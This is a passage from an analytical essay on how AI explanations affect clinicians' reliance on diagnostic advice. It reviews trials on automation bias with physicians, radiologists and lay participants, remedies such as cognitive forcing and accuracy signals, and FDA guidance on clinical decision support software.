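In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, without any information about the patient. The main results concern four conditions that doctors often find harder to recognise on dark skin, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points when they had it.

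The physicians gained most, 25.8 points, when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. With written reasons, they gained 17.7 points. MIT's news office reported that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" (Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). The averages support this, but the 8.1-point gap could easily be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written reasons to a 4.4-point advantage.

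The physicians' accuracy did not detectably fall when the AI was wrong, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acted as a "cognitive firewall" against bad advice.

However, physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Each saw two photographs from the main conditions that the AI had misdiagnosed, for a total of 306 decisions. At their overall accuracy, they would have got about 35 of these right without the AI, or roughly nine for each kind of explanation. Even if every physician had copied the AI's mistakes, the fall would have been small and hard to detect.

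A better test would count how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, including when their own was also wrong. For example, a doctor whose wrong diagnosis would have led her to order a biopsy might switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis, which calls only for a cream. The switch would leave the patient worse off without changing the doctor's accuracy.

The lead author told MIT's news office that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training. This is plausible for conditions they know well, but in this experiment the diagnoses they had in mind were wrong almost nine times out of ten, which made them a poor check on the AI.

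The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. Their final accuracy was about 33%, although the AI was right about 80% of the photographs in the main set. If a is the share of those cases in which a physician put the right diagnosis first, and her accuracy stayed at 11.5% when the AI was wrong, then

0.8 × a + 0.2 × 0.115 = 0.33

and a is about 38%. So when the AI gave the right diagnosis, physicians put it first less than half the time. They did often include it lower down, since the right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time. In a clinic, that could be a sensible way to use the AI, because a doctor can test for several conditions before choosing a treatment. But it is hard to call this appropriate reliance when the physicians' caution cost them so many right answers.

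Xu and colleagues had a good reason to think that expertise mattered anyway. They gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is fairer than the one with the public, who had an easier task. Its weakness is the measure of deference. The researchers called a participant deferential if he or she was right only when the AI was right, and a participant could earn this label without deferring to anyone. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right 11.5% of the time, would have a chance of

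0.885 × 0.885 = 78%

of being wrong about both photographs that the AI got wrong. The label therefore partly measures how little someone knows about skin disease. It also makes less surprising another result, that deferential participants tended to do worse without the AI.

Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when the AI gave written reasons than when they worked without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08. This might help patients even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who can tell when she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

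### Deciding before or after seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the advice. Half the participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction. The other half saw the prediction with the photograph, made a decision, and then reconsidered it with the prediction hidden.

Final accuracy was about the same whether or not people saw the AI first, for both the public and physicians. But more people met the definition of deferential when they saw the AI first. Among the public, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group that read written reasons. Only about 19 physicians saw each combination of order and explanation, so that rise amounts to about four people.

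On this evidence, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research that seems to support the opposite order. In that research, suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

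These findings are compatible. A doctor who sees the advice early is more open to it, so she gains more when it is right and loses more when it is wrong. A doctor who decides first will probably resist good and bad advice alike. If so, the best order, like the best explanation, depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. The doctor in the sepsis case had already decided to give more fluid when she opened the explanation. Deciding first should have protected her from bad advice, but she changed her mind anyway.

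### Radiologists and three kinds of output

Spitzer and colleagues provide the best evidence that an explanation can help specialists. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, which produced 2,020 assessments. The radiologists typed their answers instead of choosing from a list.

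One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (p = 0.04). Neither the list nor the single diagnosis significantly improved accuracy over having no AI.

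The list's poor performance is surprising because doctors make lists of possible diagnoses themselves to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stopped considering diagnoses that weren't on it.

A simpler explanation is that the radiologists with the list received worse advice. GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, but its first choice on the list was correct for only 13. The difference between the reasoning and the list was 15 percentage points, which is larger than the 9.7-point difference between the radiologists who saw them.

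Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice and the explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still did best. When they looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, its advantage disappeared. Radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. As the researchers point out, this second analysis leaves out the patients for whom the format made the most difference. But for those patients the formats also differed in whether the advice was right, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the explanation.

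The rates at which radiologists followed the advice are more informative. Each range in the table covers cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones.

| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation, but they accepted right advice more often. Because this benefit came with little or no extra over-reliance, it would satisfy the condition above for almost any value of c. But GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis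 for only four patients, so the 30% is based on very few cases.

The radiologists also do not seem to have checked the reasoning steps very closely. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained an error and 91% of the time if it was sound. The two figures come from different patients, so the comparison is imperfect. But if the reasoning helped because doctors could verify it, we would expect errors in it to make them more hesitant.

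The best explanation improved the radiologists' decisions, as the fifth standard requires. But GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists, so the explanation did not lead to complementary performance.

### Why the trials disagree

Xu and colleagues favour expertise as the explanation, and it is probably part of the answer. It fits the difference between medical students and physicians. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a radiology study in which specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting bad advice, though it still sometimes misled them. But they cite another study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Very experienced radiologists also followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

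How well people could do the task without help may matter at least as much as their training. The table compares three groups.

| Group | Right without AI | Change when the advice was wrong or biased |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people judging moles | 69.7% | −14.6 to −21.1 points |
| Hospital clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure | 73.0% | −9.1 to −11.3 points |
| Primary care physicians diagnosing skin disease | 11.5% | No detectable change |

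The hospital clinicians were experts working on common conditions, yet wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about ten points. Their accuracy fell less than the lay people's, perhaps because of their expertise, although the tasks were very different. The physicians whose accuracy did not fall had done so poorly on their own that it could hardly have dropped further. A trial tests experts' resistance to wrong advice much better when they do well without help, and the trial by Jabbour and colleagues comes closest to that.

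How much it helps to reject bad advice also depends on the task. If there are only two options, a person who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one, but a radiologist who rejects GPT-4's wrong diagnosis still has to think of the correct one. An explanation could therefore make her much better at spotting mistakes without making her own diagnoses much more accurate.

The format of an explanation matters, and prose seems to influence clinicians most. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser et al., 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps in a study of 85 healthcare practitioners who interpreted chest X-rays with an AI. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. The map may have helped by showing practitioners where to look for the feature the text described, so that they could check it.

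Work with dermatologists fits this idea. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that explains its diagnosis in text and marks the relevant region of the image. It raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the same kind of AI without explanations. Balanced accuracy gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight. Dermatologists, unlike most lay people, can check whether the marked region shows the feature the AI describes. But the average gain could also come from dermatologists agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right.

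How often the AI errs can reverse a result even if nothing else changes. Xu and colleagues chose photographs so that the AI would be right about ten times out of 12 for the public, which is close to how it performed on other images. If it had been right only half the time, and people had responded to each kind of advice in the same way, written reasons would have changed their accuracy, compared with the prediction alone, by

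0.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 6.5 = −0.85 points

instead of the 2.9-point gain that they produced in the experiment.

This matters for the physicians' results because the researchers chose photographs so that the AI would be right about 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy on the four main conditions was only 48%. A clinic using the same model would see many more mistakes than the physicians did. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which an AI with 47% accuracy widened the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin, while a more accurate one narrowed it. Current language models are much stronger than the GPT-4 models in these trials and presumably make fewer diagnostic mistakes, but they may also give more convincing explanations for the ones they still make.

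### What written cases leave out

All of these trials used written cases or images on a screen, which let researchers show doctors wrong advice on purpose without endangering anyone. In a real clinic, they would have to wait for the AI to make mistakes and then find out which recommendations were wrong.

However, clinicians in a vignette study can't do much of what they would normally do when they doubt a recommendation. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment could not ask how long a rash had lasted or whether the patient had recently had a tick bite, questions that matter a lot in diagnosing Lyme disease. The intensive care doctors could not give some fluid and see how the patient responded. Such bedside information might protect doctors from bad advice better than any explanation, in which case over-reliance is less of a danger in practice than in the trials.

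They could also understate it. Participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and many had no time limit. A doctor at the end of a night shift has less time and more interruptions. She may also have used the system for a year and seen it make very few mistakes, while participants in these experiments met wrong advice several times in one sitting. None of the trials followed clinicians long enough to see whether they began to read the explanations more carefully or stopped reading them.

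An accurate diagnosis on a screen does not guarantee a better outcome for the patient. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the harm that wrong decisions could cause. The next test would reveal some wrong diagnoses, but others would lead directly to the wrong treatment.

There is very little evidence from clinical use. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans that staff perform at the patient's side. Fifteen did not mention explanations. Only two showed explanations to users, and none tested whether users understood them or made different decisions because of them.

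Simulation is a compromise between a written case and a real patient. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined a mannequin in a mock intensive care room and reviewed the data for six patients with sepsis. A researcher playing the bedside nurse then asked them to prescribe fluid and vasopressor. The doctors saw AI recommendations with explanations, some safe and some unsafe, while a device tracked their eyes. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not noticeably more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They may have sensed that something was wrong without expecting to learn what it was from the explanation.

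## Can clinicians check the advice they are given?

Most of the five standards depend on the clinician recognising bad advice. The informed sceptic has to doubt only the wrong recommendations. A faithful explanation can show that the model relied on the X-ray machine, but this exposes a fault only if somebody sees that the machine shouldn't matter. Even supporters of proven accuracy expect the doctor to notice when her patient differs from the people in the trial.

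Physicians tend to expect that they could handle bad advice from an AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a literature review, found 18 studies in which most respondents (64% to 86%) agreed that a physician who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. But these surveys cover only what happens after a disagreement, and physicians won't disagree with a mistake they haven't noticed.

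### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

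Physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

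Both groups had AI advice, so part of the gap may not be automation bias at all. A physician who spotted every error would still have lost the help that the other group got from correct advice. A rough calculation suggests that the errors did mislead people. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, its score on the flawed ones was about

2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 62%.

In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians working without AI had a median score of 74% on a similar scale. The cases and doctors were different, so the comparison is loose. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, which leaves open whether the 20 hours of training helped.

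### Learning from what happens to patients

A doctor who can't find fault with a recommendation when she sees it might still learn from the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), using an invented disease and drug. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 patients, one at a time. Labels, supposedly from an AI, described half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

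The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Right answer |
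|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The 105 physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, even though they had just seen evidence against its reliability. Vinas and colleagues did not ask for this rating in the second experiment.

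Following the labels made the evidence harder to read. At the average rates in the first experiment, a physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others, so she could expect these recoveries:

high sensitivity: 27 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 = 19.5

low sensitivity: 17 × 0.7 + 13 × 0.2 = 14.5

If she remembered only how many patients in each group got better, the AI would seem right. To find the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. A hospital that monitors a sepsis system could be misled in the same way if its doctors mostly give norepinephrine to the patients for whom the system recommends it.

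Some physicians may also have misunderstood the rating. The scores for the "high sensitivity" group are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so perhaps these physicians reported that figure without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. This could explain why they rated a useless drug as effective, but not why they rated it lower for the other group.

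Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible for doctors who knew nothing else about the disease. The labels might have had the same effect if they had come from a person. An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public had similar results, and it did not stress that the labels came from an AI.

### Forcing people to think, and warning them

One remedy is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with designs they called cognitive forcing functions. A system could require people to give their own answer first, make them wait for the advice, or show it only on request. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises the effect as less over-reliance but more effort. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which could be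 a problem for vendors selling to busy doctors.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects people from following it when it is wrong. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged images for skin cancer before they saw the AI's prediction, and 53% of their first answers were right. After they saw the prediction, their accuracy rose on cases where the AI was right and fell on cases where it was wrong. They gave up too many of their own answers. Among the physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment, final accuracy was about the same whether they made their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice.

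Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again inserted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

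That is about half the loss the errors caused in the earlier trial, which is encouraging for such a simple measure. But the two cues were given together, so we can't tell from the result which one helped. The result is also an average over sound and flawed cases.

A harder problem is that the researchers planted the errors. The models behind the signal can probably spot a planted error fairly easily, but they may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. Suppose that 20% of recommendations are wrong and that the signal is green for 90% of the right ones. If it is also green for 10% of the wrong ones, the chance that a recommendation with a green signal is wrong is

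0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7%.

If the models share more mistakes and the signal is green for half of the wrong advice, the chance is 12%. A doctor who had learned to relax at a green signal would then miss many more errors. A hospital should therefore test such a signal on the system's real mistakes.

### How often the system was right about similar patients

A doctor doesn't always need to find the mistake in a recommendation. She may only need to know whether she or the system is more likely to be right about this kind of patient. Suppose there are two options, the system is right with probability p, the doctor is right with probability d, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

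p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × d].

If the system is right 80% of the time and the doctor 70%, the chance that the system is right when they disagree is 63%, and she should usually accept its answer. If the system is right for only about 55% of patients like this one, that chance falls to 34%, and she should usually keep her own answer. She can do both calculations without knowing how the system reached its answer.

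Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this kind of information with 272 American adults, who guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 80% of the cases. The researchers trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups and recorded how often the AI had been right about each group. Some participants saw the group's figure with every prediction.

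| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The prediction alone | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. On average, they also narrowly beat the AI itself, which explanations rarely help people do. But showing participants accuracy on similar cases added only 2.5 points compared with showing them the prediction alone. Participants also learned after every answer whether they were right, which doctors often don't.

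Proven accuracy may not be enough. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that they would follow it by about 31%, but their answers were not significantly better than those of people with no AI. A doctor who reads that a system is right 80% of the time may follow it more, including when it is wrong.

Figures for similar cases can mislead too. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's wrong predictions so that half came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants followed the wrong advice less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which several of the same researchers apply the study to physicians, describes the figures as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this. In those cases, people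 who saw the figures were slightly less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups did worse than people who saw neither.

Other experiments suggest the benefit is modest. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that information about the AI's uncertainty improved accuracy more than the prediction alone, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that AI predictions raised people's accuracy on a difficult task from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and that adding probabilities, heat maps or explanations made no significant difference.

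In medicine, someone also has to decide which patients are similar. Grouping them by age and blood pressure would not show that a system does badly for people on drugs that suppress the immune system. Nobody could calculate the figure for decisions with no known right answer, such as the choice between norepinephrine and fluid.

### Splitting the advice, or giving none

Some systems combine several kinds of data, such as blood results and an X-ray. If the doctor could see the system's assessment from each kind of data, a conflict might alert her to a mistake. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. The advice based on both was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed.

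| | Combined advice only | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, assessments agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice, assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed right advice, assessments conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice, assessments conflicted | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People took agreement as confirmation and made no use of conflict. Yet both assessments came from the same model and could easily share its mistakes. Over all the cars, showing them raised the following of right advice by 4.9 points and of wrong advice by 6.1. By the formula used earlier for the harm an explanation does, the split advice was worth having only if following wrong advice was less than

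0.75 × 4.9 / (0.25 × 6.1) = 2.4

times as bad as rejecting right advice. Since agreement told people nothing in this experiment, the result might be better where conflict really does predict mistakes. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means.

Tim Miller proposed a more radical change in 2023, which he called evaluative AI. The system would give no recommendation. It would set out evidence for and against each option, and the person would weigh it. For the man with pneumonia, the screen might look like this:

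| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine | Pressure still low after two litres of fluid | Can cut off blood to fingers and toes |
| More fluid | Lactate still raised | Breathing fast; first dose complete for a weight of 58 kg |

This compares the two treatments, as the doctor wanted, and gives her things to check at the bedside. She might look at the man, doubt that he weighs 58 kg, and find that he still needs half a litre.

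The proposal is a design argument, and its effect on clinicians' decisions still needs testing. Spitzer and colleagues found poor results with a list of five diagnoses, which is a reason for caution, although that list ranked the diagnoses and justified each one without giving the evidence against it. Somebody also has to choose which evidence to show, and a doctor who already favours fluid may read only the row about fluid. If the system weighs the evidence better than she does, hiding its conclusion removes its main advantage.

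### When doubt does more damage than trust

Most of these remedies aim to make people more sceptical, which could easily be the wrong aim. In the used-car experiment, people rejected the advice 30.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of those rejections were of correct advice. That is only a little better than the three-quarters expected if they had rejected advice at random.

A similar problem appeared in the 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have rejected its good advice or not known how to get good advice out of it.

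People can also misjudge how accurate an AI is. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants estimated that an AI with 80% accuracy was right about 58% of the time. They also thought they could do better with its advice than it did alone, but their answers were right only 64% of the time.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions and marks on the scan. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time. Rejecting right advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did.

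The mix of correct and incorrect advice may account for some of this. Of 50 scans, 40 would come with correct advice and ten with incorrect advice. A reader who rejected 10% of the correct advice and followed 30% of the incorrect advice would misread four scans through the first error and three through the second. If the advice were 60% accurate, the same reader would misread three and six. Counting scans also treats a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad.

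The report's title is more optimistic than its evidence. Correct advice with marks on the scan raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI. That comparison leaves out wrong advice and doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the prediction. The marks did not make reading significantly faster, perhaps because readers spent time checking them.

A hospital can't assume that more checking is better. If its system is right far more often than its doctors, warning doctors on every case could do more harm than it prevents. Warning them only on the few cases where the system is weak seems much safer.

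### What remains if checking is weak

The view that an explanation is good enough when it convinces the clinician loses the most support, because a clinician's agreement is weak evidence that the advice is right. A faithful explanation is still true if no doctor can use it, but it is most likely to help engineers who can test the system on thousands of cases.

Proven accuracy holds up better as a standard, provided that the trial tested doctors and software together, because the results will then include the harm from any mistakes that clinicians fail to catch. But if clinicians rarely catch mistakes, hospitals can't count on them to notice exceptions that the trial missed, so hospitals need figures for different kinds of patients and continued monitoring. The fifth standard also holds up, since it requires a measured improvement in decisions, however clinicians achieve it.

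The fourth standard has two parts, the doctor's defence of her decision and the patient's right to contest it. If the doctor can't recognise bad advice, her defence protects the patient less, and the right to contest becomes more valuable because it brings in someone with different information. For example, the man's daughter could correct his recorded weight without judging the recommendation.

Staff can check a system's advice without knowing how the model reached it. They can confirm the inputs, look up the system's record on similar patients, ask for an independent second opinion, or examine the patient again. *Do as AI say* suggests that new users could work through a library of test cases chosen to show where a system does well and badly, though the best way to do this is still unknown. A hospital could repeat the exercise every few months, using new cases with planted errors, and count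 how many errors its doctors catch. It should also count the correct recommendations they reject, or it may train them to distrust a system that is usually better than they are.

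## What medical regulators treat as enough

Clinicians often miss bad advice, yet an important American rule depends on their being able to review it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. A developer whose software qualifies can sell it without asking the FDA to examine it first. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, sets out the four conditions in the law:

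- The developer does not intend the software to analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and monitors.
- The software displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- The developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, and does not intend her to rely primarily on it when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

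The FDA expects a doctor to rely on her own judgement, so the review condition is closer to the view that she must be able to justify her decision than to the view that an explanation is good enough when it convinces her. It is almost the opposite of the second view, since software would not qualify if its developer wanted doctors to act mainly because they found it convincing. The condition does nothing to help the patient contest the decision, and software that advises patients or their carers directly cannot qualify.

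The condition also depends on what the developer intends, so the software might still be exempt even if doctors followed its recommendations without opening the explanation. The government can regulate exempt software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but only after giving notice and allowing time for comment.

### What the FDA asks software to show

The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information in plain language, even if the algorithm is a trade secret. The right-hand column applies them to the invented sepsis case.

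| What the FDA recommends | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, users and patients | For intensive care doctors treating adults with suspected sepsis |
| The inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Body weight, which staff should measure and not estimate |
| How the developers built and tested the software | Records from two large city hospitals; results for patients over 65 |
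| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | Weight 58 kg; no urine output recorded |

Much of this resembles the minimal criteria that Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues proposed. The facts about the patient go beyond those criteria, and they could have revealed that the man's weight was wrong.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how strict the test can be. One product, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and clinicians have plenty of time to consider them. It fails because clinicians can't tell which details it takes from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which key variables influenced a recommendation. Another product, which ranks treatments for depression, fails because clinicians can't read the full studies behind the ranking or see which studies best match the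 patient. A tool for chronic lung disease passes. It uses only the patient's age and daily step count, makes comparisons with similar patients, and points out days with missing data.

The "key variables" are the closest the FDA comes to requiring a faithful explanation. The guidance recommends no test, such as erasure, to check that the displayed variables influenced the output. It does tell developers not to leave out important inputs, so if the sepsis system's developer knew that it relied on the type of X-ray machine, they would have to disclose this. Otherwise, they could in good faith present a sensible list of blood pressure, lactate and breathing rate.

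It is also unclear how much reviewing a doctor has to do. In one example that passes, software ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor the full reports of the studies it used, with a short summary of each study's strength. Reading 12 reports at 20 minutes each would take her four hours. Most doctors would presumably read the summaries, which the developer wrote.

### Urgent decisions

In 2026 the FDA changed where its guidance deals with urgent decisions, but the effect is much the same. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions did not count as merely supporting or providing recommendations, according to King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*. The revision of 6 January 2026 dealt with urgency mainly under the review condition. It also moved the discussion of automation bias there, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.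 An article in the National Law Review pointed out that a sentence from the old approach remained and suggested this was an oversight. The FDA deleted the wording on 29 January.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not invite public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". One change concerned software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks a specific directive falls outside the exemption, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This seems sensible because developers no longer have to add a worse option just to produce a list.

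Software for urgent decisions still fails the FDA's test, however well it explains its advice. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that time pressure increases automation bias, citing a 2004 conference paper. It gives several pairs of examples to show which software passes and which fails.

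| The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The device rules apply |
|---|---|
| Risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate care |

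The guidance does not define "urgent" in minutes or hours. A doctor could easily read a page of explanation within 24 hours, so urgency seems to depend partly on how serious and immediate the danger is, not only on whether she has time to read.

The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a regulated device. The system in the invented case would also be a regulated device, for at least three reasons. It analyses a medical image, the chest X-ray. It recommends norepinephrine alone, although more fluid was also a reasonable choice, so the FDA's leniency towards single recommendations would not apply. And the man's blood pressure is dangerously low, so the doctor has to decide quickly.

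Suppose the developer removed the X-ray, used only separate test results, and listed both treatments with the relevant passages from clinical guidelines. The doctor would then get much closer to the comparison she wanted, but the system would still be a device because the decision is urgent. By contrast, the FDA says that software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood results to recommend several options for intravenous fluids can meet the first three conditions. It could be exempt if it also allowed proper review.

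The FDA, then, does not accept an explanation as a substitute for regulatory review when advice is urgent, but it does for other advice, which is harder to defend. The AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes for each case, and the planted errors still seem to have misled them. Time to review advice may be necessary for catching mistakes, but it doesn't appear to be enough.

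### What regulated devices disclose

Developers of software that counts as a medical device usually have to satisfy the FDA before selling it. For many devices, this means showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The ImmunoScore had no such predecessor and went through a fuller review. In premarket review, the FDA therefore comes closest to treating proven accuracy as enough, although it also considers risks and labelling.

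A device's label must give adequate directions for use, and the maker of a prescription device must also tell clinicians about relevant hazards and precautions. No general rule requires a device to give reasons for each output. The ImmunoScore shows a chart of contributing factors anyway, but the chart could not have exempted it from review. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have published voluntary transparency principles that encourage developers to disclose more.

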